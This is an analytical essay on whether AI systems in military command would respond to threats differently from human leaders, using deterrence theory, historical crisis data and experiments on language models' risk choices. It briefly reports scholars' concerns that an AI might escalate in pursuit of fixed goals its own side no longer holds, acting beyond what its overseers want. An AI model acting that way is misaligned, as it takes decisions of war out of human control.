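# Would AI decision-makers be more or less deterrable than human leaders?

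## What is deterrence, and what would an AI decision-maker be?

Deterrence is the use of a threat to stop someone from doing something they have not yet done. For example, a government might threaten to bomb a neighbour's airfields if the neighbour's army crosses the border. If the threat works, it does so by persuading the neighbour's leaders that they would lose more than they would gain by crossing, since their army is still just as able to cross.

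Theorists developed ideas about deterrence with human leaders in mind. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to assess situations and propose responses, and could eventually let it choose the responses too. People disagree about whether threats would influence such a system more or less than they influence a president or a general. One argument is that a machine has nothing to threaten because it has no fear, fatigue, voters or life to lose. The opposing argument is that a machine that calculates without fear would interpret threats more accurately than a frightened leader and respond to them more reliably.

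### The parts of a threat

Strategists distinguish deterrence from compellence, the use of a threat to make someone stop, reverse or start an action. Coercion includes both deterrence, such as a threat meant to prevent an invasion, and compellence, such as a threat meant to force a withdrawal from an occupied province. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a study of automated nuclear threats, gives several reasons why compellence is usually harder. A target that obeys a compellent threat visibly gives in, which embarrasses its leaders, whereas leaders who are deterred from invading can claim they never planned to. People also tend to be more resolved when defending the status quo than when trying to change it, and a concession can leave the target weaker in the next dispute.

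Threats also differ in whether they rely on punishment or denial. Punishment inflicts pain in return for an action, and a state threatens it by aiming missiles at an attacker's cities. Denial makes the action itself fail, as minefields and air defences do. Denial depends only on the target's interest in success, not on its capacity to suffer, so it matters a good deal when the target is a machine.

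A threat needs credibility, which is how likely the target thinks the other side is to carry it out. A government that fully intends to carry out its threat can still fail to deter if the target thinks it is bluffing. Nuclear threats are especially hard to make credible because a state that uses nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed opponent risks its own destruction.

A threat also needs an assurance, meaning that the target must believe it will be spared if it holds back. If the neighbour's leaders expect to be bombed whether or not they cross the border, the warning gives them no reason not to cross. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, takes this condition from the economist Thomas Schelling, whose work in the 1960s is still the source of most of the field's vocabulary.

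### A simple model of the target's choice

Suppose that a target gains B if it acts and no punishment follows, loses C if punishment does follow, and gets zero if it holds back. Let p be the probability of punishment as the target judges it. The expected value of acting is then

(1 − p) × B − p × C

and holding back is the better choice when this falls below zero, which happens when

p > B / (B + C)

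The quantity on the right is the deterrence threshold, written p*. It is the probability of punishment above which acting no longer pays.

Suppose the target gains B = 10 if it acts and goes unpunished, and loses C = 90 if it is punished. The threshold probability of punishment, p*, is then 10 / (10 + 90), or 10%. If the target thinks the probability of punishment, p, is 5%, acting is worth 9.5 − 4.5 = 5, so it acts. If it thinks p is 15%, acting is worth 8.5 − 13.5 = −5, so it holds back, even though it sees an 85% chance that the threat is a bluff. Large threats can therefore deter without being very believable.

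The result depends heavily on how much the loss counts in the target's decision. If the target gives C half its weight, the threshold rises to 18%, and at a tenth of its weight, to 53%. If the target gives C no weight, p* = 10 / 10, or 100%. No threat of punishment short of certainty will then stop it, and even certain punishment leaves it indifferent between acting and holding back.

Denial, unlike punishment, lowers the target's chance of gaining B. Suppose B is 10 and the target loses 2 by making an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. A target that doesn't care about punishment will still hold back if it thinks failure is more than 80% likely, because even a 20% chance of gaining 10 is worth only 2.

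This model makes the rival claims about AI easier to compare. The claim that a machine has nothing to lose is about C, and it is true only if the system also gives no weight to other losses, such as those of the state it serves. The claim that a calm, calculating machine reads threats better is about p. Reading threats accurately could make a machine easier to deter with a serious threat but harder to deter with a bluff. Reliability concerns the comparison between p and p*. An angry or exhausted leader may act even when p is well above p*, and so may a machine whose output varies from one run to the next.

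Voters and domestic rivals can change the value of holding back, which the model sets at zero. If a leader has publicly promised to act and would lose 10 by backing down, the threshold in the worked example doubles to 20%. A lack of assurance also makes holding back less attractive. A target that expects a 20% chance of punishment even if it holds back has an expected loss of 18 from restraint, which raises its threshold from 10% to 28%. B depends on the decision-maker's goals, whether its own or given to it by someone else. An AI that only advises a human can alter that person's estimate of each of these terms.

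The model is crude, since it covers a single decision and leaves out what the other side might do next. But it separates several things that people conflate when they say "an AI cannot be threatened."

### Deterrability and peacefulness

Deterrability is how far a decision-maker's choices change when the likelihood or severity of a threatened cost changes. It is easy to confuse with peacefulness. No threat has deterred a system that never attacks, because that system had no attack to give up. Imagine three systems that each face the same crisis many times, once with no threat of punishment and once with a 20% chance of it:

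| System | Attacks with no threat | Attacks with a 20% chance of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | 0% | 0% |
| Deterrable | 80% | 10% |
| Indifferent to threats | 80% | 80% |

Most governments would prefer the peaceful system as a neighbour, but the threat affects its choices no more than it affects the indifferent system's. If a new version or new instructions gave the peaceful system a reason to attack, nothing in its record would suggest that a threat could stop it. Testing whether an AI is deterrable requires changing the threat while keeping the rest of the situation the same, because a count of how often it escalates doesn't show whether threats affect its choices.

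The result also depends on which values of p are compared. A perfectly consistent calculator with a threshold of 10% always attacks at p = 5% and never attacks at p = 15%, but it behaves the same way at 20% as at 80%. An experimenter who tested only the higher values would wrongly conclude that threats have no effect on it.

### Rule, agent and adviser

Talk of "AI in command" can refer to quite different arrangements, and a threat acts on each of them differently.

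A fixed automatic rule is a response that engineers write in advance, such as launching if sensors register certain events. The best-known example is Perimeter, a Soviet system that was only partly automatic. Such a rule does not estimate p or compare B with C. Schwartz and Horowitz write that computers do not take into account that using nuclear weapons would be irrational or enormously costly unless someone has programmed them to. A threat made after the rule is running does not affect it. Threats can still influence the people who decide whether to build the system or switch it on or off.

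A reasoning AI agent with delegated authority is an AI decision-maker in the full sense because it chooses among military or diplomatic actions itself. It takes in reports and messages, including an adversary's warnings, compares the options and orders one without waiting for approval. Because the agent receives threats as input, deterrence is at least possible, but how much a threat changes its choice is an open question. Lonergan points out that delegation also weakens a government's assurances if the government cannot easily take back the authority, or if its adversary merely suspects that it cannot.

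In AI decision support, an AI adviser gives a human assessments, forecasts or options, and the human decides. The human is still the one to deter, but their beliefs about how likely and how severe punishment would be now come partly from a machine. How much this matters depends on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A commander with two minutes to approve the only option on the screen is formally taking advice, but this may differ little from delegating the decision to the AI.

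### What a language model is

The AI systems that could serve as agents or advisers today are mostly language models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They are trained on large amounts of text and answer, reason and act through language. A language model computes a probability for each word or fragment of a word that could come next in a text. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce different answers. When a model is connected to databases, search and other programs, it can carry out a task over many steps, and developers then call it an agent.

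Developers first train the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of writing, adjusting its billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. That writing includes diplomatic histories, textbooks on deterrence and many war novels.

Human raters then compare two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers use many such comparisons to train a separate scoring model that predicts the raters' choices. In the usual formula, an answer that scores one point higher than another has about a 73% chance of being preferred. The developers then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Many also use ratings generated by other AI models, and tasks such as programming where software can check the result.

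Nobody enters a value for C at any stage of training. If a language model in a simulated crisis treats the loss of a city as a reason to hold back, it probably does so because human writers do and because raters preferred answers that did the same. But raters may also reward a measured tone in general, which could make a model peaceful but not deterrable, because it would lean towards restraint whatever the other side threatened.

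### Human control and military use in late 2026

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some kind of public commitment that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models on nuclear policy, lists them as the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel.

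The statements collected in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* vary in wording. In May 2026, the Trump administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for both informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. In February, India's foreign secretary spoke only of the decisions. Pakistan has said it supports the principle and urges other nuclear-armed states to endorse it. Russia told this year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgment plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. In January, Schwartz and Horowitz had described Russia as a state without such a pledge.

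In American military usage, a human is "in the loop" only if they must select and authorise each specific target. A human "on the loop" can interrupt an automated action, but the system does not need their approval to proceed. The nuclear-armed states have agreed on no common definition, and in July 2026 the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major ones on how to apply or enforce the principle of keeping a human in the loop. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) gives the vote as 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that all the nuclear weapons states opposed the resolution or abstained.

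Most recently, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. His account, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention nuclear weapons or define "major". Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

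These promises mostly concern the AI agent with delegated authority. They leave the AI adviser largely unrestricted, since a human can remain in the loop and still rely on a machine's assessment. Current military activity also centers on the adviser. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the US, Chinese and Russian militaries are bringing AI into both conventional and nuclear command systems, and he worries that commanders under pressure will choose from options that an algorithm has drawn up.

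The American case is the best documented. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial language models, had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the portal at the end of August (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Commercial models also run on classified networks, including in Maven, the Palantir software that US forces use to analyse battlefield data. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models, according to an official cited in Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Anthropic had asked for contract terms restricting the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous lethal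 weapons, while the department had insisted on "all lawful purposes". The dispute shows that the Pentagon will not let a supplier rule out handing such decisions to a language model, but not that it plans to do so. Everyday use is more modest. One official told Vincent that staff must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in.

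## How reliably are human leaders deterred?

Human leaders often give way to threats, but they also start wars despite serious and repeated warnings. To judge whether an AI would be easier or harder to deter, we need to know roughly how often human leaders do each. Over decades of research, political scientists have estimated that threats succeed anywhere from less than 20% to almost 60% of the time. Much of this variation comes from differences in what they count as a threat and as a success.

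### Counting deterrence

The best-known count of how often deterrence works is by Paul Huth and Bruce Russett, who studied "extended immediate deterrence". Deterrence is extended when the defender threatens to fight for a third country. It is immediate when the defender makes the threat in response to a particular challenge, such as an army massing on that country's border. General deterrence keeps most states from mounting a challenge at all, because they already expect resistance.

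*What Makes Deterrence Work* (Huth and Russett, 1984) examined 54 cases from 1900 to 1980, and *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* (Huth, 1988) used a revised list of 58. According to *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon, 2002), Huth and Russett counted 34 successes in the revised list, or almost 60%. They counted a threat as successful if the attacker won no major concessions by threatening force and stopped short of fighting that killed more than about 200 people.

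Threats worked more often when the defender had the stronger forces near the scene and close economic and political ties with the country it was protecting. A formal alliance made no consistent difference. Huth later stressed the defender's ability to deny the attacker a quick and decisive victory, which suggests that leaders weighed denial as well as punishment.

*Testing Deterrence Theory* (Huth and Russett, 1990) reports that statistical models using factors like these classified 78% of outcomes correctly in the first version and 84% in the later one. Guessing "success" for every case on the revised list would have been right 59% of the time. Leaders' responses therefore followed a pattern, although the researchers scored the models on the same cases they had used to build them. The details of the pattern are less certain. *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence* (Signorino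 and Tarar, 2006) rebuilt the analysis so that attacker and defender each anticipate the other's choices, and found that alliances do matter.

Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein made a more basic criticism in *Deterrence* (1990), where they reviewed two versions of the list. Of the 67 cases they examined, they accepted only 10 as real deterrence encounters, and at most two of those as successes.

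The two teams agreed on what immediate deterrence was but disagreed about what counted as evidence of it. Huth and Russett relied on behaviour, such as public warnings and troop movements. Lebow and Stein wanted historical evidence that the attacker seriously meant to attack and the defender seriously meant to resist. They excluded the Moroccan crisis of 1911 because they thought Germany never seriously considered attacking France, and they doubted that Iraq's 1961 threat against Kuwait was more than a bluff.

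Some disagreements were about how to label a case. When Syrian forces entered Jordan in 1970 and then stopped, Lebow and Stein called it successful compellence because the attack had already begun, while Huth and Russett called it successful deterrence because the fighting stayed below their threshold for failure. For about a week in May 1967, Egypt kept Israel from attacking Syria. Lebow and Stein were willing to count that as a success of sorts, but Huth and Russett coded the case as a failure because Israel attacked in June.

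Lebow and Stein are right that a leader who never meant to attack gives no evidence that threats work. But some of the cases their standard excludes could be successes of deterrence. A government that meets resistance early may drop its demands before anyone draws up a war plan, and a historian who finds no plan may then conclude that the government was never serious.

### Counting compellence

Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, assembled 210 episodes in which one state explicitly demanded that another change the status quo and threatened force if it refused. He left out threats between states already at war. He kept probable bluffs, because the target of a threat has to judge it without hindsight. The target complied in full in 87 episodes, or 41.4%. The rate varied a good deal with the circumstances:

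| Circumstances | Threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening state mobilised or displayed its forces | 162 | 50.0% |
| No such display | 48 | 12.5% |
| Threatening state had nuclear weapons and the target had none | 33 | 18.2% |
| Any other nuclear balance | 177 | 45.8% |
| Threatening state had the larger military budget | 163 | 36.2% |
| Threatening state had the smaller military budget | 47 | 59.6% |

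The figures for displays of force are what we would expect if leaders respond to evidence that a threat is serious. Quick surrenders should, if anything, produce the opposite pattern, because a state has no reason to mobilise once its target has given in.

More surprisingly, targets complied less often with threats from states that had nuclear weapons or larger military budgets, even though those states could do more harm. Sechser suggests that giving in to a powerful opponent carries higher reputational stakes. A target may not believe a strong neighbour's assurance that conceding once will prevent another demand next year.

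In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann applied a stricter test to the same dataset, counting a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the threatening state used no force. Nuclear-armed states succeeded 20% of the time (only ten cases) and other states 32% of the time. After they adjusted for the stakes, conventional strength and other factors, the predicted rates were 29% for nuclear-armed states and 41% for others. Chance could have produced that difference, so it is not good evidence that nuclear weapons make threats less effective.

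Their explanation is about credibility. Nuclear weapons make C, the target's loss from punishment, enormous, which lowers the deterrence threshold. But a nuclear attack would also hurt the attacker badly through sanctions, isolation and new enemies, and few demands are worth that. Threatened leaders can therefore reasonably put the probability of punishment below even a very low threshold. In 1979, for example, Iran did not release the embassy hostages despite the American nuclear arsenal.

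Other researchers have found that nuclear-armed states win crises more often. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that the data behind such findings mix successful threats with successful wars. The 1991 Gulf War, for example, appears as an American victory, although it was fought because Iraq had rejected the ultimatum. They cite an estimate that about 85% of the observations in a leading crisis dataset involve no coercive threat.

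*Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30%. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser, 2026) argues that both camps wrongly neglect how states choose which crises to enter. A state that enters a crisis it could have stayed out of has already taken its opponent's arsenal into account.

### Why a success rate can mislead

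Successful deterrence often leaves no trace, because a government that considers an invasion and drops the idea because of the likely response may never issue an ultimatum or move troops. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) point out that general deterrence has already failed by the time a crisis begins. Crisis datasets therefore miss most of the leaders whom threats influence most easily.

Fearon showed that this problem can make credible threats look useless, in addition to hiding successes. The model from the previous section gives a simplified version of his argument. Suppose two governments would each lose 90 if a defender fought back. An opportunistic government that stands to gain 10 has a threshold of 10%, while a determined one that stands to gain 200 has a threshold of 69%.

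If an opportunistic government and a determined one both expect only a 5% chance of resistance, both start a crisis. A weak threat that raises their estimate to 15% then makes the opportunist back down. If both expect a 50% chance of resistance, only the determined government starts a crisis, and a strong threat that raises its estimate to 60% fails. Someone comparing these crises would see the weak threat work and the strong one fail, even though greater credibility gives both governments more reason to hold back.

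Fearon finds the same pattern in German behaviour. In 1903 Germany sent gunships to collect debts from Venezuela, expecting no trouble from the United States. President Theodore Roosevelt concentrated his fleet in the Caribbean and issued veiled warnings, and Germany accepted arbitration, although Roosevelt probably would not have gone to war. In 1914 Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia, knowing Russia might well fight. When Russia mobilised, German leaders believed the threat but still went ahead.

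Some crises also end in bargains. Hitler did not attack Czechoslovakia in September 1938, but only because Britain and France let him take part of it. Both teams eventually classified this as a failure of deterrence, but a smaller concession would have been harder to classify. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*, which covers 1895 to 1985, adds compromise as a third outcome between success and failure.

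### Threats that leaders misjudged

Case histories are less tidy evidence than rates, but they can show what a leader got wrong. Jervis's premise in *Deterrence and Perception* is that a threat's effect depends on how the target sees the world, which may be very different from how the threatener sees it. The target can misjudge how painful or how likely the punishment would be. The threatener can misjudge what the target wants or how bad the target thinks its alternatives are.

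Theodore Roosevelt warned the factions in a Cuban conflict that he would send troops if they damaged American property. Both sides thought American intervention would help them, so both started damaging American property.

*Japan, 1941.* Japan's leaders had no doubt that the United States would fight if they attacked Pearl Harbor. Many of them expected a limited war, after which the Americans would accept Japanese control of East Asia. They judged the probability of retaliation (p) correctly but badly underestimated its cost (C).

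Japan's leaders also thought that they would lose much of the position they had built up if they held back. Even when punishment is certain, acting is the better choice if the expected punishment is smaller than the expected loss from restraint. To deter Japan, the United States would have had to convince it that American forces would keep fighting for years, but American leaders did not try because they thought this was obvious. A more believable American promise to fight would have made no difference.

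*The United States, 1950.* As American-led forces advanced in Korea, the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai warned the United States not to cross the 38th parallel into the North. The forces crossed it, and China entered the war. Jervis writes that American leaders did not intend to threaten China and assumed that everybody knew this. They failed to see that Beijing considered an American conquest of North Korea a danger worth fighting over. They misjudged p because they assumed China saw them as they saw themselves.

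*Argentina, 1982.* Argentina's military government seized the Falkland Islands in April, during an economic crisis and a wave of protest at home. Its leaders thought Britain was very unlikely to fight for a small and distant territory. Britain sent a naval task force and demanded that they withdraw, but they stayed, and lost the islands in June. The error was again about p, and it persisted despite the evidence of the approaching fleet.

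Leaders can also fear a threat too much. Jervis calls this self-deterrence, and his example is the British belief in the 1930s that Germany would destroy London from the air at the start of a war. British planners overestimated the damage from each ton of bombs by a factor of 25, and the German air force existed mainly to support ground troops. Few people in government had a reason to check these estimates. The Royal Air Force owed its independence to the idea that bombing wins wars. Supporters of appeasement could use the estimates to argue for conciliation, and opponents could use them to argue for rearmament.

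### Wishful thinking under political pressure

Jervis's British example involves what psychologists call motivated error, a mistake that suits the person who makes it. Lebow built a general account of failed deterrence on the same idea. He studied crises in which one state challenged another's commitment, expecting it to back down. He found that in most of them the challenger had no good evidence for expecting this. The defender had stated its commitment clearly and repeatedly, and had the means to honour it. Most of the challengers ended up retreating or fighting.

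Lebow's explanation is that these leaders needed a success, usually because their position at home was under threat, their strategic situation was getting worse, or both. Leaders who see no way to back down tend to assume that the adversary will back down instead. They then discount warnings that their policy is heading for disaster.

According to Stein's study of Egypt in 1969, President Nasser's government could not accept Israel's occupation of the Sinai but was too weak to retake it, so it began a limited war of attrition. It planned to inflict casualties that Israel would find hard to bear, and assumed that Israel would not escalate to stop them. Israel responded with bombing raids deep inside Egypt.

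Lebow's claim goes further than the simple model, in which political need raises the threshold but doesn't change how likely the leader thinks punishment is. Lebow argues that this need also lowers the leader's estimate. Suppose pressure at home raises a leader's threshold from 10% to 20%, while the evidence supports a 25% chance of punishment. A leader who reads the evidence accurately still holds back, but one whose need for a success has lowered the estimate to 15% attacks. If Lebow is right, a more forceful threat may make an attack more likely, because it adds to the sense of danger that is driving the leader to act.

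### The case that leaders gambled reasonably

Rational-deterrence theorists reply that a gamble can be sensible and still end badly. Suppose a thousand leaders would each be deterred only by a 10% or higher chance of punishment, and each correctly estimates the chance at 5%. All of them act, and about 50 are punished. Those 50 become famous failures of deterrence, and observers can easily conclude afterwards that they ignored the warnings.

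Fearon reads July 1914 partly in this way. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, privately thought Russia was about as likely as not to fight, according to his assistant's diary. But he discounted signs that Britain might join in, which Fearon thinks was not unreasonable, since the British government was preoccupied with Ireland and had an incentive to bluff. When a clearer British warning reached Berlin on the night of 29 July, Bethmann responded by cabling Vienna twice to urge restraint, though too late to change anything.

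The reply also applies to part of the Falklands case. Britain had announced in 1981 that it would withdraw its only naval patrol ship in the area, so Argentina's leaders had some reason to think Britain would not fight. They had much less reason to think so once the British task force had sailed. Japan's decision looks less reckless if holding back would also have meant a heavy loss, but its leaders still made a serious mistake in expecting a limited war.

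An analyst can make almost any failure fit deterrence theory by deciding afterwards that the threat was weak or the attacker unusually determined. Lebow and Stein's count of two successes in ten can't show whether Fearon's selection effect or Lebow's wishful thinking is the better explanation, because both predict few successes among the most credible threats. Records of what leaders believed at the time are better evidence, and they seem to support Fearon's explanation in some cases and Lebow's in others.

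### What to measure an AI against

Using 41% or 60% as a pass mark for an AI decision-maker would be a mistake, because human leaders chose their crises, and those who were easy to deter mostly stayed out of them. In a simulation, the researcher decides that the language model will face a crisis. Other things being equal, a model that reasoned exactly like an average head of government should therefore back down more often in the simulation than real leaders did in the historical cases.

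The fairer baseline is a decision-maker who responds to threats, but unevenly. Human leaders seem to back down more often when the opposing forces already in place could stop them and when the other side visibly prepares to act. They can badly misjudge how much they would lose in a war, and they sometimes fear dangers that do not exist. To compare an AI with them, a researcher would put both through the same crisis and vary the threats in the same way.

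Another useful test would vary the pressure to act while keeping the evidence about the threat the same. More pressure can reasonably lead a decision-maker to accept a higher risk of punishment, but it shouldn't change its estimate of that risk. If the estimate falls as well, the AI is making the mistake that Lebow found in human leaders.

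## Do threats work without fear or fatigue?

Human leaders respond to threats, though unevenly, and the obvious explanation is that threats frighten them. Long crises also exhaust them. A machine that felt neither fear nor fatigue might fully understand a warning and carry on anyway.

### The case that threats would be weightless

The best evidence for this view comes from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region above the eyes that helps connect emotion to choice. According to *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026), a study of emotion and choice in a small language model, these patients can describe a risk fluently but still tend to take it.

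In 1994 psychologists introduced the Iowa Gambling Task to study the problem. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, in which a player starts with a $2,000 loan and draws 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card, but their penalties are so large that the player loses money on them overall. The other two pay only $50 a card but make money overall. Most healthy players gradually shift towards the $50 decks, while the patients keep going back to the $100 decks.

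The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues concluded that emotional reactions in the body steer people away from bad options. On this account, someone can know about a danger without that knowledge affecting their choice, and a machine with no body or emotions would always be in that position.

In the simple model, such a machine could estimate the probability of punishment quite accurately and list everything its side could lose, yet give that loss no weight in its decision. Only a threat of denial could then reliably stop it.

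### What Payne and Johnson claim

Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, traces human strategy to evolved emotions and social instincts. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Payne (2018) argued that nuclear weapons did not change the psychology of strategy, because humans still decided whether to use them, but that AI could, since "strategy as crafted by an AI need not be susceptible to fatigue or emotion". He developed the argument in the books *Strategy, Evolution, and War* (2018) and *I, Warbot* (2021), and in 2026 he ran language models through simulated crises.

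Payne writes that what would shape a machine's strategy is "a matter of considerable debate", and that developers might build in some imitation of human motives. He does not say that a machine would ignore threats. His main worry is that an AI would pursue goals that its own side no longer holds. People often discover how badly they want something only after fighting starts, and an AI with fixed instructions to protect its side's credibility might escalate before that side could reconsider.

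People dislike losing what they have more than they like gaining the same thing, a tendency psychologists call loss aversion. Payne expects AI not to share it, and he thinks this favours attackers. In the simple model's earlier worked example, counting losses double would lower a human's threshold from 10% to about 5%, so a weaker threat would be enough to deter them. This suggests that an AI without loss aversion would be harder to deter from attacking. It might also be easier to compel, because it would be less reluctant to give up territory it already held.

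James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy, goes further. He writes in the abstract of *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2020) that "existing theories of deterrence are not applicable" in the age of AI, but his conclusion limits this claim to classical theories that assume rational human actors. He calls the discussion "largely a theoretical and speculative endeavour", because nobody has yet seen how AI affects deterrence in a real crisis.

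Johnson's reasons concern signals more than feelings. An opponent in a crisis often wants both to show resolve and to avoid a fight. Johnson fears that an AI built to pursue tactical advantage would miss the opponent's wish to avoid a fight, or even mistake an attempt to calm things down for the prelude to an attack. He cites a tentative finding from a RAND Corporation wargame that machines would read such signals less reliably than humans. He suggests that deterrence theory would become "effectively redundant" only for crises in which machines make most of the decisions, a case he labels the most speculative.

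In *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, Johnson warns that replacing human empathy and intuition with AI would be destabilising, but he grants that AI might avoid skewed risk judgements and groupthink.

An AI that misread signals would misestimate p or not believe that restraint would spare it. Either mistake could start a war, but neither comes from a lack of fear. The AI systems Johnson had in mind were also mostly programs that optimise a fixed goal and could not read a diplomatic note as a language model can. So neither scholar shows that a threat needs fear to work.

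### What fear and anger do to human judgement

If threats work on people through fear, frightened people should judge risks to be higher and behave more cautiously. Experiments broadly support this. In a 2001 study, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found that fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of risk and made safer choices, while angry people gave optimistic estimates and took more chances.

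Lerner and other colleagues found the same difference in a field experiment with almost a thousand Americans a few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They prompted some participants to dwell on what frightened them about the attacks and others on what angered them. The angry group judged future dangers to be less likely than the frightened group did.

Later reviews mostly agree. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) report in *Sparks of Rationality* that these reviews find fear tends to reduce risk-taking and anger tends to increase it, although the size of the effect varies between tasks. They also cite evidence that fear makes people more sensitive to losses.

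A threat can provoke fear or anger. Suppose leaders will attack only if they think the chance of punishment is below 10%, and the evidence supports an estimate of 12%. A calm leader holds back, and so does a frightened one who estimates 20%. A leader enraged by the threat might estimate 8% and attack. The state making the threat cannot easily predict which reaction it will get.

These experiments mostly involve ordinary people making choices with small or imaginary stakes, often after something unrelated has upset them. Heads of government have advisers and more time to think. The experiments are therefore better evidence of the direction in which fear and anger change people's decisions than of how large the effect would be on a president.

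### Fear in October 1962

Payne takes the Cuban Missile Crisis as a sign that human psychology is not necessarily a weakness in strategy. Robert Kennedy's memoir and the recordings of ExComm, the president's advisory group, show people feeling their way "amid great confusion and fear".

Both leaders in the Cuban missile crisis saw the danger. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to Kennedy that the two of them were pulling on a rope with the knot of war tied in it, and that pulling harder would only tighten the knot. The next day a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy held off on the retaliatory strike that his advisers had planned for such an event. That evening his brother privately told the Soviet ambassador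 that American missiles would leave Turkey. On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

It is much less clear that fear made the difference. A decision-maker who felt no fear would also have looked for a way out if they put the chance of nuclear war at one in three and cared about millions of deaths. Payne himself describes Kennedy's behaviour as deliberate and calculating. Fear and calculation both favoured caution, so we can't tell from the crisis which of them produced it.

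Fear didn't always make people cautious, either. The missiles in Cuba were so dangerous that some of Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb them before they became operational. Fear had not stopped Khrushchev from sending them, because, as Payne notes, he failed to anticipate what would follow.

### A cost can count without hurting

The main reply to the weightless argument is that an agent can assign a large negative value to an outcome without feeling anything about it. Navigation software does not dread tolls, but they deter it in the narrow sense that matters here. It routes drivers around a toll road more often when the toll rises, and stops avoiding the road when the toll falls to zero.

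The evidence from brain-damaged patients is also weaker than it first appears. Ho and colleagues note that in later research on the Iowa Gambling Task, players' bodily reactions often accompanied or followed their knowledge of which decks were bad, so the reactions may not cause good choices. In one study they cite, IQ often predicted performance better than emotional intelligence did. Some of what looks like useful feeling in healthy people may therefore be ordinary reasoning.

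Language models can learn from penalties too. Ho and colleagues had small models play the same card game, and the models learned from wins and losses about as fast as people do.

An earlier experiment came closer to a threat. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) told models to score points in a game, but attached imaginary pain penalties or pleasure rewards of varying intensity to some options. In at least one case each, most responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and two other models stopped maximising points once the stipulated pain or pleasure passed a certain level.

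By contrast, two Google models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2, avoided the pain however mild it was, so a harsher penalty would not have deterred them any more. None of these models needed to feel pain for the word to affect its choice, although a penalty in a game is very different from the loss of a city.

Newer AI models behave more like the calculator in the simple model. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens, and GPT-5.1 valued it at 9.3, close to the average payoff of 10. Many leading models of 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, treated choices in quite different settings as arithmetic, and details such as legal constraints barely changed what they chose. Claude Opus 5 was more averse to risk than these models, and the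 setting affected its choices more.

These gambles had even odds and mostly involved gains, so they reveal little about how the models would treat a small chance of catastrophe. But they show that a system can respond to a stated loss or gain without being frightened.

The weightless argument is partly right. A human brings a fear of death to every decision, whether or not anyone mentions it, but the value of C in a machine depends on its training and instructions. If a government tells an AI to hold a city and doesn't mention the damage retaliation would do, the AI might give that damage too little weight. That would be a fault in its goals, which its makers could correct without giving it feelings.

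### When fear makes a target harder to deter

Fear can also defeat the purpose of a threat, most dangerously by encouraging a pre-emptive attack. Thomas Schelling called the problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Johnson notes that decision-makers under stress tend to overestimate both the chance that an adversary is about to strike and the advantage of striking first.

Suppose a state that strikes first loses 30 units, whatever the enemy was planning, while a state that waits loses 100 if the enemy attacks and nothing if it does not. Waiting is better as long as the chance of an enemy attack is below 30%. If the evidence supports a 20% chance, a calm leader waits. But if the enemy's preparations frighten the leader into putting the chance at 40%, the leader attacks, even if those preparations were only meant to deter.

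A frightened leader may also freeze. This does little harm when the threat is meant to deter, because a leader who does nothing has complied. It matters more in compellence, where the target has to act before a deadline, because outsiders can't tell a government that is still deciding whether to withdraw its troops from one that has refused.

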